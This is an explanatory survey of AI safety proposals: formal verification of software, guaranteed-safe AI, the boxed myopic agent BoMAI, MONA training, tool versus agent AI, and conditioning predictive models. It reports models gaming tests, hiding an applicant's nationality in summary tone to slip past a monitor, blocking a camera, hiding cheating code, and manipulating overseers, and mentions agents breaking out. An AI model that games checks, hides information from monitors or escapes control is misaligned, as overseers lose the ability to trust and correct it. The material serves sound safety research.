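Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a faster approach. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, and Claude also found long-hidden bugs. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The libraries came from a Google project that tests software by feeding it vast numbers of automatically generated inputs. A proof can cover every possible input, but these tests can only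 try a sample, because a 64-megabyte file has about 500 million bits, each of which can be 0 or 1.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of these proofs. They apply to 239 points where test programs call the libraries, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. They establish that the program will finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its built-in checks, but not that its output is correct. For example, a library that never crashes could still swap the left and right lungs in a hospital scan.

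Another risk is that the proof describes a different program. Tolmach and Klaus recount a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the description in the original paper on the method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Anthropic's project reduced this risk by proving properties of the compiled code, although the proofs still depend on the model of the processor and operating system.

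### Claims about the physical world

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose extending the method to powerful AI in general. People would write the specifications, an AI would produce programs and proofs that they comply, and hardware would run only programs that have a valid proof. Their central argument is that even a superintelligent system cannot prove a false theorem, so people could use its work without understanding or trusting it.

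*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader framework with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a probability. For example, an AI that sets drug doses might be guaranteed to have a less than one in a million chance of causing a fatal overdose.

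The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most ε if the model is right, and the chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters is δ. Then

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million but there is a 1% chance that the model omits a dangerous interaction between two drugs, the bound is just over 1%. More work on the proof would barely lower it. The hospital would have to test the model against the real world, which a proof checker cannot do.

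Many important questions have no agreed formal statement. If doctors ask which drug is best, somebody must decide how to weigh recovery against side effects and how long to follow the patients. A proof could establish that drug B is best under a particular statistical model of the hospital's records, but not that next year's patients will resemble last year's. The AI could also write the specification and the world model, which would save labour, but people would then have to trust the AI or check both themselves.

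Dalrymple and colleagues favor making these assumptions explicit because experts can inspect and dispute a written model more easily than the assumptions inside a neural network. Their approach is most convincing for limited tasks that engineers understand well. For example, engineers can set a fixed maximum hourly dose for an insulin pump and prove that its software never commands more, even if nobody can define good medical care.

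## Boxed myopic AI, which plans only to the end of an episode

A doctor can score medical advice without a formal definition of good care. Reinforcement learning can use such scores as rewards, but the system may then seek power over the people or machines that supply them. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) that should eventually have no reason to do this. BoMAI maximises only the reward it receives in the current episode, and it cannot affect the outside world until that episode is over.

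### A door that ends the episode

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The operator types messages, reads BoMAI's replies on a screen and enters rewards between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI gets zero reward for any steps that remain. A time limit ends the episode if the operator never presses the button. The operator can then leave and act on what BoMAI wrote, but by then BoMAI has received all the reward that counts in its planning.

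Suppose an operator asks which of a hospital's drugs to use, and the system can find two answers. The operator would score answer A at 0.8 and answer B at 0.7. But answer B would persuade the operator to connect the computer to the internet the next day, which would let the system earn 100 in later reward through outside influence.

| | Reward in this episode | Later reward | Total for a myopic agent | Total for a far-sighted agent |
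|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Answer B | 0.7 | 100 | 0.7 | 100.7 |

A myopic agent chooses A, which is worth 0.8. A far-sighted agent chooses B even if the plan would probably fail, because B is worth 0.7 + 100p, where p is the probability that the plan works. This is more than 0.8 whenever p is above 0.1%.

A boxed myopic AI gives zero weight to any reward after the episode ends. The steep discount rate that Armstrong suggested in 2012 would give weaker protection. At a discount factor of 0.5 per hour, a reward above about 1.7 million that arrived a day later would still make B the better choice.

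However, BoMAI is only indifferent to outside influence and does not avoid it. If the operator would score both answers at 0.8, BoMAI would have no reason to prefer A.

### How BoMAI learns and plans

BoMAI has to learn how the room works. It considers a vast set of world-models, which are programs that predict the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. Each episode involves three procedures:

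1. Choosing a world-model. BoMAI starts with a prior over the models and updates it by Bayes' rule. At the start of the episode, it selects the single most probable model.
2. Planning within the episode. If the episode has m steps, BoMAI chooses the actions that maximise the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ according to that model.
3. Deferring to a mentor. With probability min(1, η · IG), BoMAI sets its own plan aside, and a human mentor chooses every action in the episode. IG is the information BoMAI expects to gain by exploring in this way, and η is a constant that the designers choose.

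Because the mentor, who is not the operator, sometimes takes over, BoMAI doesn't have to explore by trying random actions. If η is 2, the mentor takes over with probability 20% when the expected gain is 0.1, and 0.2% when it has fallen to 0.001. BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of calling the mentor falls towards zero.

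### Matching the mentor

Let Bᵢ be the expected reward in episode i when BoMAI acts, and Hᵢ the expected reward if the mentor acts instead. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1,

lim inf (Bᵢ − Hᵢ) ≥ 0 as i → ∞.

For any margin, however small, BoMAI falls short of the mentor by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes. The proof shows that BoMAI's chosen model eventually predicts accurately what would happen under its own plan and under the mentor's actions. Since BoMAI picks the best plan according to the model, it can't keep doing noticeably worse than the mentor.

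The proof assumes that BoMAI's initial set of possibilities includes the true world-model and the mentor's true way of acting. Cohen and colleagues expect but do not prove that BoMAI will do far better than any person, because people learn only a fraction of what their observations could teach them.

### Losing the incentive to affect the world

The safety result is harder to prove because BoMAI plans with a model it has learned, and that model might be wrong about where rewards come from. One model might treat the reward as the number the operator enters, and another as the number stored in the computer's memory. Both make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory, so BoMAI cannot tell from its data which is right. An agent that planned with the second model might trick the operator into starting a process that later changed the stored number.

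Cohen and colleagues therefore chose a prior that favours models in which the outside world stands still during an episode. Each model can use unlimited memory between episodes to catch up on outside events, but only ℓ cells during an episode. Other things being equal, its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 1/2, each extra cell halves the weight. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter also penalise programs with more internal states, because a program can use extra states as memory.

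They call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in that episode. An agent that plans with a benign model sees nothing to gain from influencing the outside world. The safety theorem is

lim P(BoMAI uses only benign models from some episode onwards) = 1 as β → 0.

The theorem assumes that any model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model does. Intuitively, every accurate model has to represent the room, while one that is not benign also has to represent changes in the outside world.

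Cohen and colleagues offer preliminary evidence from ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard. For each task, they took the agents that scored above the median and used neural networks, and found the one whose widest layer was smallest. In tasks with two to four variables, that layer had 8 to 24 units. In tasks with six to eleven variables, it had 64 to 128, and in two tasks with 24 variables, it had 400 and 1,600.

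These figures suggest that larger environments take more memory to handle, but the assumption is only a comparison between models of the same room that differ on the source of the reward. Cohen and colleagues suggest a closer test, comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it.

A stronger memory penalty can also slow learning. Suppose the true model needs 1,000 more cells than a crude one. With β = 1/2, BoMAI needs about 1,000 bits of evidence to prefer the true model. With β = 1/1,024, it needs about 10,000. Designers cannot tell from the theorem how small β must be in practice, so if they chose a very small value for safety, they might have to wait much longer for a competent system.

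### From the theorem to a real room

Both guarantees apply in the limit, without specifying when they take effect. A system could do serious harm before the episode from which its models are always benign. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the early period would be fairly safe, because BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door ends its reward, probably long before it knew enough about the outside world to form elaborate plans involving it.

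Nobody could run BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the whole world under a huge number of models. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable" and hope it will guide practical designs, as the theory of minimax search came before strong chess and Go programs. A practical version would need its own safety argument, because approximating the calculation might change which models the system favours.

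The room also has to keep information from leaking out during an episode, because BoMAI might otherwise be able to get help from outside in time to raise its reward. In the proposed design, the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum between the layers, and types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the structure. Cohen and colleagues also consider whether the operator could signal to the outside by blocking neutrinos, though a person stops only about one every few years. They think a large company could afford such a room.

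Even a perfectly sealed room does not ensure that BoMAI gives good advice. If a hospital asks for a plan for a five-year drug trial, the operator has to score the plan before any patient enrols. BoMAI therefore gains by making the plan convincing, and correctness helps only as far as the operator can recognise it. A counterfactual oracle's reward is also limited to one answer, but that answer can be scored after the real outcome is known.

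Cohen and colleagues do not consider this kind of deception dangerous, because people can discover the mistake and try again. They suggest asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against its proposal. That is reasonable for a mathematical argument, but a mistaken trial plan could harm patients for years before anyone noticed. Their 2021 paper also describes a version that earns reward by giving the operator information that improves the operator's forecasts.

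BoMAI might also threaten to cause harm after the episode unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent the harm by doing nothing after leaving.

Myopia restricts BoMAI's objective without reducing its ability to reason. If someone changed the program to add up rewards across episodes, it would choose answer B in the example above without learning anything new.

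### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

BoMAI calculates its plans explicitly, so its designers know what it maximises. Developers of current systems train neural networks and have less direct control over the networks' goals, but they can choose which rewards the training reinforces. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a way to choose these rewards, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

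Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action according to all the reward that follows it in the episode. MONA reinforces each step only according to

rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the consequences. The system can thus learn to take useful early steps, as long as the overseer can see why they are useful.

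The method targets reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward for behaviour its designers do not want. It addresses only hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor now to earn undeserved reward later.

In a coding experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model had learned to cheat. Given the task of sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

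Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, questioned whether myopia fully explains this result. A trivial test can be correct, so myopic training doesn't discourage a model from writing one. Lindner, who worked on MONA, replied that the grader probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. Myopia removed the reward for making the second step easy, and the higher scores for thorough tests probably kept the tests useful.

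In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on that summary. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the highest possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

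The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning beat that score by hiding the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. A Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 was described as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", while an otherwise identical English applicant was described as having "very little disposable income". A monitor that looked for references to nationality almost never flagged the summaries. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

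The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in, but agents trained with MONA did not. MONA also removed this behavior from an agent that already blocked the camera every time, which suggests that it changes the agent's incentive and doesn't only prevent the agent from discovering the strategy.

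### What MONA gives up

MONA almost by definition earns less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a blunder until they saw how the game went. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have given it a low rating, so a program trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it.

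How much capability MONA loses depends on the overseer's foresight. If the approval equals the future reward that a human expert would earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert, a result similar to BoMAI's guarantee about its mentor. If the overseer has perfect foresight, MONA finds the best possible strategy. In Camera Dropbox, agents with less accurate approval had to plan further ahead to complete the task, which brought them closer to the point where cheating begins.

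Overseers could improve their foresight by running the task forward, but this can bring the cheating back. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on decisions by a separate, fixed model, the trained model learned to pass that model hidden information about nationality. Overseers have to approve a step based on whether it looks sensible, not on how it turns out.

An overseer can also misjudge what an action will lead to. Filan describes an objection by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI writes the first paragraph of a book and a person imagines the rest. If the person fails to see that the book will become propaganda for AI, their approval rewards the first step towards it. In the hospital example, a myopic system prefers answer A by 0.1. If the overseer mistakenly thinks B will be more useful later and gives it 0.2 more approval than A, the system learns to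 prefer B.

MONA does not prevent hacks within a single step either. In the coding task, a model could write code that listed the expected output for each test, and discouraging this required a penalty on long code. A shorter planning horizon does not always worsen performance. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead loses 91. A shorter horizon also does not guarantee that an agent will avoid longer hacks, because it can take the first step of a hack by accident and then find the rest within its horizon.

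In early 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could probably still notice and correct reward hacking before it did serious harm. That reasoning looks weaker since OpenAI's agents broke out in July 2026.

Follow-up evidence is limited. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the published data for the grid experiment and confirmed that agents cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning and never after MONA. It did not rerun the experiment at full scale or cover the two language-model experiments.

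Heath also replaced the perfect approval signal with one that a simple classifier had learned from examples. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It may have avoided cheating only because it had learned so little. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, while the original experiment used about a million. Longer training might make the agent competent or teach it to cheat by blocking the camera. Most of the new results also come from single runs.

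## Tool AI and whether agents outperform it

MONA has an overseer judge a system's steps during training, but the finished system can still act. Tool AI would leave every action to people. Karnofsky (2012), then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case for it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The piece criticised the organisation where Yudkowsky worked, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

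### A map that leaves the driving to people

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and look at another. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick anyone, because it only runs a calculation and shows the result. He thought a far more general system could work the same way. He also thought this "ought to be our default picture" of advanced AI, since practically all existing software could run as a tool.

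One objection to tool AI was that a planner may need more data, and that gathering data is itself an action. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which reprints the argument, Karnofsky answers that a tool takes its data as fixed. If more data would help, the tool displays what to collect and why, and people decide whether to collect it. They could let the tool collect some kinds of data without asking once experience had shown that this was safe.

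Yudkowsky replied later in 2012 that a tool would be harder to make safe than it sounds. A planner for hard problems cannot check every possibility, so its answer depends on how it searches. Even for the Rubik's Cube, people needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves. A tool that outdid people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code. Yudkowsky also doubted that software displays its plans by default, since cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs buy shares without human approval.

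He also worried about how a tool would present its results. A chess program can recommend moving a pawn, but its reason is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool names a DNA sequence whose protein will cure a cancer, doctors can't confirm this by reading the sequence. They would want an explanation they could follow, so designers might build a program that picks explanations by predicting what readers will believe. Such a program would choose its words for their effect, as an agent chooses its actions. One reader suggested that the tool choose a plan first, then work out how to present it in a separate calculation. This would keep the tool from favouring plans because people are easily persuaded to accept them, though its designers would still have to define a good explanation.

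A map program that only displays routes still affects traffic. The essayist Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that directions are useful only because drivers follow them, and that this can make traffic worse. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a town by two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes N/100 minutes when N drivers use it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, and each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. The town then opens a shortcut that takes almost no time and lets drivers use both narrow roads. If a map program shows each driver the fastest route, all 4,000 take the shortcut, and each journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, 15 minutes longer than before. No driver gains by going back to a wide road, because that journey would take 85 minutes.

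### Would the best plan be to build an agent?

Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool's plans might lead people to give up the restriction. A tool looks for the plan that makes the best use of its owners' resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be better at the job than any of the staff. For almost any goal, the best plan might therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan need not say so openly, because it might do this only as a side effect, or lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

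Whether the tool has a reason to push for this depends on how it scores plans. Let V(p) be the value of plan p if people carry it out, and A(p) the probability that they do. Suppose a hospital's managers ask for a plan to increase recoveries, and the tool finds these options:

| Plan | Extra recoveries if carried out, V | Chance that managers accept, A | A × V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors run a new trial | 100 | 0.9 | 90 |
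| The system orders drugs and runs trials itself, and the plan says so plainly | 150 | 0.2 | 30 |
| The same, but the plan hides the handover in an appendix | 150 | 0.8 | 120 |

A tool that maximises V would recommend the handover, as Armstrong predicts, but hiding the handover would not raise V and a refusal would not lower it. A tool that maximises A × V would choose the hidden version. Armstrong's further claim, that the tool is motivated to make people turn it into an agent, therefore doesn't follow for a tool that maximises only V. Drexler (2019) draws the same distinction in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Optimising advice for its results favours manipulating clients, whereas optimising for the results of an action, given that clients take it, does not.

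This protection has gaps. The tool that maximises V gives the plain and hidden versions the same score, so it might print the hidden one by chance, just as BoMAI might give either of two answers with equal rewards. Designers could reduce that risk by requiring every plan to list the permissions it needs. Acceptance can also enter the score unintentionally, which is a harder problem. Developers train models on answers that people prefer, and customers keep the advisers whose plans they like. Drexler warns that competition may favour systems that produce perversely appealing messages.

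One commenter on Armstrong's essay argued that a tool told to make a plan and stop would not create an agent, because the agent would not stop. Another answered that the instruction limits only what the tool itself does, so it could print a plan for creating an agent and then stop.

### The price of waiting for people

Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools commercially, partly because people are slow. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, and the software becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

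1 / (h + (1 − h)/k).

If a human accounts for a fraction h of the time a process takes, faster software can never speed up the whole process by more than a factor of 1/h, a limit known as Amdahl's law. For example, if a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, faster software can at most double its speed. Or suppose a hospital's software takes nine minutes to prepare a treatment plan and a doctor takes one minute to approve it. If the software becomes 100 times faster, the process takes 1.09 minutes, and the doctor accounts for 92% of it. As the software gets faster, removing the doctor would save a larger share of the total time.

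People can also add mistakes. In "advanced chess", human players compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, people left most of the play to the programs and chose among their suggestions. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves. Those who rely on a tool may also lose the skill they need to check it, like drivers who follow their satnav.

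Drexler accepts that the need for speed will push people to hand over tactical decisions, such as steering a missile or trading shares, but expects them to keep strategic ones. An insulin pump has to respond quickly, while a hospital's managers can spend a month deciding whether to open a cancer ward. People can approve automatic responses as part of a strategy, so keeping control of the strategy need not slow emergency responses. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options to choose from.

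This is a good reason to expect senior managers to keep the final say, but it still leaves agents a lot to do, since much of an organisation's work is small, frequent decisions. Human approval can also become a formality. Gwern describes signs that pressure of work was turning the overseers of American military drones into rubber stamps.

### Learning by choosing what to try

Gwern also argues that agents will become more intelligent than tools, because a system can learn more from data it selects. Suppose a drug works at every dose above some threshold between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and at none below it. Each trial tests one dose. Researchers who choose evenly spaced doses in advance need about 1,000 trials to find the threshold to within a milligram. A system that sees each result before choosing the next dose can start at 500, move to 250 or 750, and keep halving the range. It needs ten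 trials, because 1,000/2¹⁰ is just under 1. If ε is the permitted error as a fraction of the range, the number of trials falls from about 1/ε to about log₂(1/ε). The advantage is much smaller when results are noisy, as they are with real patients, though Gwern notes that adaptive designs can still gain 50% or more over simple ones.

A tool could get the same benefit by printing "try 500 milligrams next" and waiting for doctors to report the result. It would learn as much from the ten trials as an agent would, and the main drawback would be the time it takes the doctors. For a problem like this, the supposed gap in intelligence is really another effect of delay.

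The delay becomes prohibitive when learning takes a huge number of attempts. Gwern's example is a robot arm learning to grip an object. Suppose a grip takes ten correct movements in a row, and a random movement is correct one time in ten. Random attempts then succeed once in ten billion, so a dataset of them would probably contain no successful grip to learn from. An arm that keeps testing variations on its best attempt can improve gradually. If a person had to approve a million attempts, at ten seconds each, the approvals would take 116 days without a break.

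Developers can sometimes avoid this problem by letting a system practise in a simulation. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players. According to Gwern, playing against itself then raised it from professional to superhuman level, partly because it could explore positions that never appeared in the human games. It learned as an agent, but only in simulated games. The finished program could have served as a tool that suggested moves, and in the 2016 match against Lee Sedol a person placed its stones on the board.

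AlphaGo's improvement is imperfect evidence for the value of agency, because self-play also gave the program more games, more computing and a different objective, winning instead of matching human moves. A cleaner experiment would give one trained model the same problem and the same amount of computing under three conditions: answering at once, asking people to run experiments, and running the experiments itself. Comparing the first two would show how much new data helps, and comparing the last two would show how much relying on people limits the model.

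Gwern offers a short general proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to take no action except communicating. If T is the set of things a tool can do, A is the larger set open to an agent, and V is success at the task, then

max V over A ≥ max V over T.

The inequality holds for the best possible choices, but a trained agent may not make them. Gwern accepts that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting helps, and a planning horizon long enough for exploration to improve its results. The inequality also doesn't account for harm, since V measures only success at the task.

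Much of Gwern's other evidence concerns choices inside a program. Attention mechanisms let a network concentrate on the most relevant parts of its input, and some networks spend more computation on harder questions. Other programs choose training examples or design new networks. These methods can improve performance, but a tool could use them too, since concentrating on one corner of an X-ray is not an attempt to influence anyone. Gwern replies that there is no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment, and that a system can do more as its control extends further into that environment. That may be true, but a hospital can still decide whether its software may order drugs.

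The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks that training on fixed data is hard to beat as a way of turning computing power into intelligence. He estimates that 99.9% of the computing power used to build GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, went into learning to predict text, and that a light additional stage made it useful. Barak expects people to build agents and find them useful, but he thinks large predictors will supply most of the agents' intelligence.

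AlphaGo partly fits this account, since it learned to play at a professional level by prediction. But the share of computing spent on a stage of training is a poor measure of how much that stage matters, since AlphaGo's last stage took it from professional to superhuman play. Barak's figure also predates the reinforcement learning that developers now use to improve their models' reasoning.

### Many services instead of one agent

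The debate so far has mostly compared one general tool with one general agent. Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that advanced AI need not be a single system. In his proposal, called comprehensive AI services, many systems would each perform bounded tasks and together cover everything a general agent could do. Some of them would develop new services, so the collection could improve without any one system rewriting itself. Some services could be agents, but the others would not need a general agent in charge.

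Drexler applies this to curing cancer. Writers on AI risk have worried that a superintelligent agent with this goal might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler would divide the work among several systems. Some might model tumours or design molecules, while others plan experiments and check the plans for faults. People would decide which projects to fund and which treatments to try on patients, as laws and institutional rules already require.

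Drexler argues that competition would keep each component focused on its task, because one that spent effort on anything else would perform worse and developers would reject it. Separate systems could also check each other's work. In a later proposal, the open agency model, Drexler describes systems that propose plans, advise people on which to choose and carry out bounded tasks. For example, a travel service could use one system to suggest trips, another to compare them and a third to book the trip the customer picks.

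Some of this resembles current practice. In *Import AI 441*, Clark (2026) credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of interacting services. Drexler's later summary, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, reports that systems with many components now dominate and that "agentic" workflows organise behaviour around particular tasks.

The safety argument is weaker when the same general model runs many of the services. A booking service built on such a model has a bounded task, but the model may also be able to write software and persuade people. The service's limits then come from its instructions and permissions, which are easier to change than the model's abilities. Drexler's point about competition is also somewhat weaker, because a developer who reuses a general model does not have to pay to train a specialised one.

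Drexler acknowledges that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. Services that can build anything could build a dangerous agent, and several connected services might start to behave like an agent even if nobody intended it. People might also deliberately build systems to make as much money as possible. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that tools that forecast and plan, even if they are not dangerous themselves, immediately make any agent that can consult them better at getting what it wants.

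### How the forecasts turned out

Karnofsky's forecast looked fairly good for a while, because early chatbots answered questions on a huge range of subjects but did little else. One commenter in *AGI isn't just a technology* is surprised that language models are so intelligent yet show so little agency, a gap that safety theorists had not predicted. Another replies that the models show plenty of agency, since they learned from text written by agents and produce plans even when nobody asks for them.

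By 2023, companies were already trying to turn these models into agents. A reply in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* credits Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI, but argues that Gwern's forecast was winning because agents were worth so much money. Karnofsky was roughly right about which kind of system would come first, but in 2025 and 2026 developers turned predictors into agents, much as Gwern had forecast. They used reinforcement learning to train the predictors to complete tasks, and scaffolds to let them act.

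*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers cannot simply decide to make a docile tool, because they train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and training for effectiveness also makes the systems behave more like agents. One example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated on programming tests without being asked to, by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. Users reported that it hid some of this code in other files.

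This is good evidence that training a model to complete tasks can produce unwanted initiative, but it is much weaker evidence about models trained only to predict. It also exposes a weakness in Karnofsky's proposal, which depends on programmers being able to find the instruction to carry out a plan and replace it with one to display the plan. Developers can still take away a model's scaffold and internet access, which limits what it can do to the world. But if training has rewarded the model for getting results, the text it writes may still be aimed at getting them. The system would then look like a tool from the outside but would not be the aimless calculation that Karnofsky had in mind.

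Commercial use has moved much further towards agents. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Its engineers increasingly direct and review the work, so the figure doesn't measure who decides what to build. This division of labour is close to the one Drexler expected, with AI systems making many of the small decisions and people making the large ones.

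The commercial shift shows that customers value agents, but it is weak evidence that tools must be less intelligent. OpenAI's model produced most of its October mathematics from single prompts, without running experiments in the outside world. Allowing a system to act also does not guarantee that it will be competent, since even the best agents fail at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Refusing agency most clearly limits a system in work that consists of acting, such as driving a car, and in learning that requires more real-world attempts than people can supervise. For other work, a tool may be slower and more expensive to use but just as able to find the answer.

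Some researchers would accept those drawbacks. Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute want developers to build tools and avoid systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once. Competition makes such restraint difficult. Karnofsky thought that anyone who rushed to release an agent to gain power would ignore safety theory, so security measures would be needed to stop them. One commenter compared agents to the atomic bomb, arguing that people were bound to build it once they knew it was possible. Another replied that nobody seems to have built a cobalt bomb, a proposed nuclear weapon with especially lasting fallout, but added that building an agent might require only knowledge and a powerful enough computer.

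People can also turn tools into agents gradually, without any race for power. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's essay described the usual routine of writing a program that answers a question and then, once its answers are reliable, letting it act with as little human input as possible. The administrator had learned from many errors how to stop such programs from doing damage, but the programs still caused surprises.

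## Language models used only as predictors

A language model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, only predicts text. Developers turned such models into agents by training them further and adding scaffolds. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines whether people could leave a powerful model as a pure predictor and still get advanced research out of it. The idea is to describe a document that would be useful if it existed and have the model predict its contents.

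### Predicting a document that does not exist

Hubinger and colleagues compare a base model's training data to the view from a camera. Events in the world lead people to write things, some of that writing reaches the internet, and developers collect part of it. To predict this text well, a model needs to represent some of what produced it, including who wrote it and why.

A prompt then serves as evidence about those events. If somebody will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure is almost certainly there today. In the same way, the opening of a document implies things about its author. A hospital could use this in three steps:

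1. Its doctors write the title page of a paper, dated 2035, on which of their three drugs worked best.
2. The model gives more weight to the authors and circumstances that would probably produce such a page, and less to the others.
3. It continues the page with text that those authors would probably write.

A language model used only as a predictor outputs text that is likely to follow its prompt, and that text may be false. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), it wrote that no single solution exists. That was a reasonable prediction of what a document with that heading would contain. When they changed the heading to present the text as a technical report from ARC, a research group, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. This was a more serious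 attempt, but the promise did not guarantee that the rest of the document would contain a solution. This version of GPT-3.5 had also been trained with some reinforcement learning, so it was not a pure predictor.

Predictions also depend heavily on which texts the model learned from. *Chronologic* compared the probabilities that base models gave to authentic answers from old texts. The base version of Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, did best in every category. Some modern models scored below chance because they gave modern wording a higher probability than the authentic wording. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914 matched the style of the period better than a modern model, though its text was less coherent.

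In informal tests, GPT-3.5 tended to write as someone living in the present, even when the prompt gave a future date. Putting a future date on a prompt's title page may therefore fail to produce a real forecast. Developers might fix this by attaching the true date and web address to every training document, so that operators could ask for text from a particular site and year.

### Who would have written it?

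The more impressive the document, the less likely it is that a person wrote it. Let q be the quality that the operators ask for, H the hypothesis that a person wrote the document, and A the hypothesis that a powerful AI did. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | q) / P(H | q) = [P(A) / P(H)] × [P(q | A) / P(q | H)].

In the following invented example, an AI has a 0.1% chance of being the author before anyone specifies the quality.

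| Document requested | Chance that a human author reaches this quality | Chance that an AI author does | Resulting probability of an AI author |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good paper | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 0.5% |
| The best paper in ten years | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 83% |
| A century of progress in one paper | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 | 99.998% |

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990 the players would have been people, but by 2022 they would almost certainly have been machines.

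If a language model predicts a paper whose author might be a hostile AI, the predicted paper could be designed to manipulate its readers. This is dangerous even if the model is not superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues point out that nobody should trust advice from a person who is trying hard to act like a hostile superintelligence.

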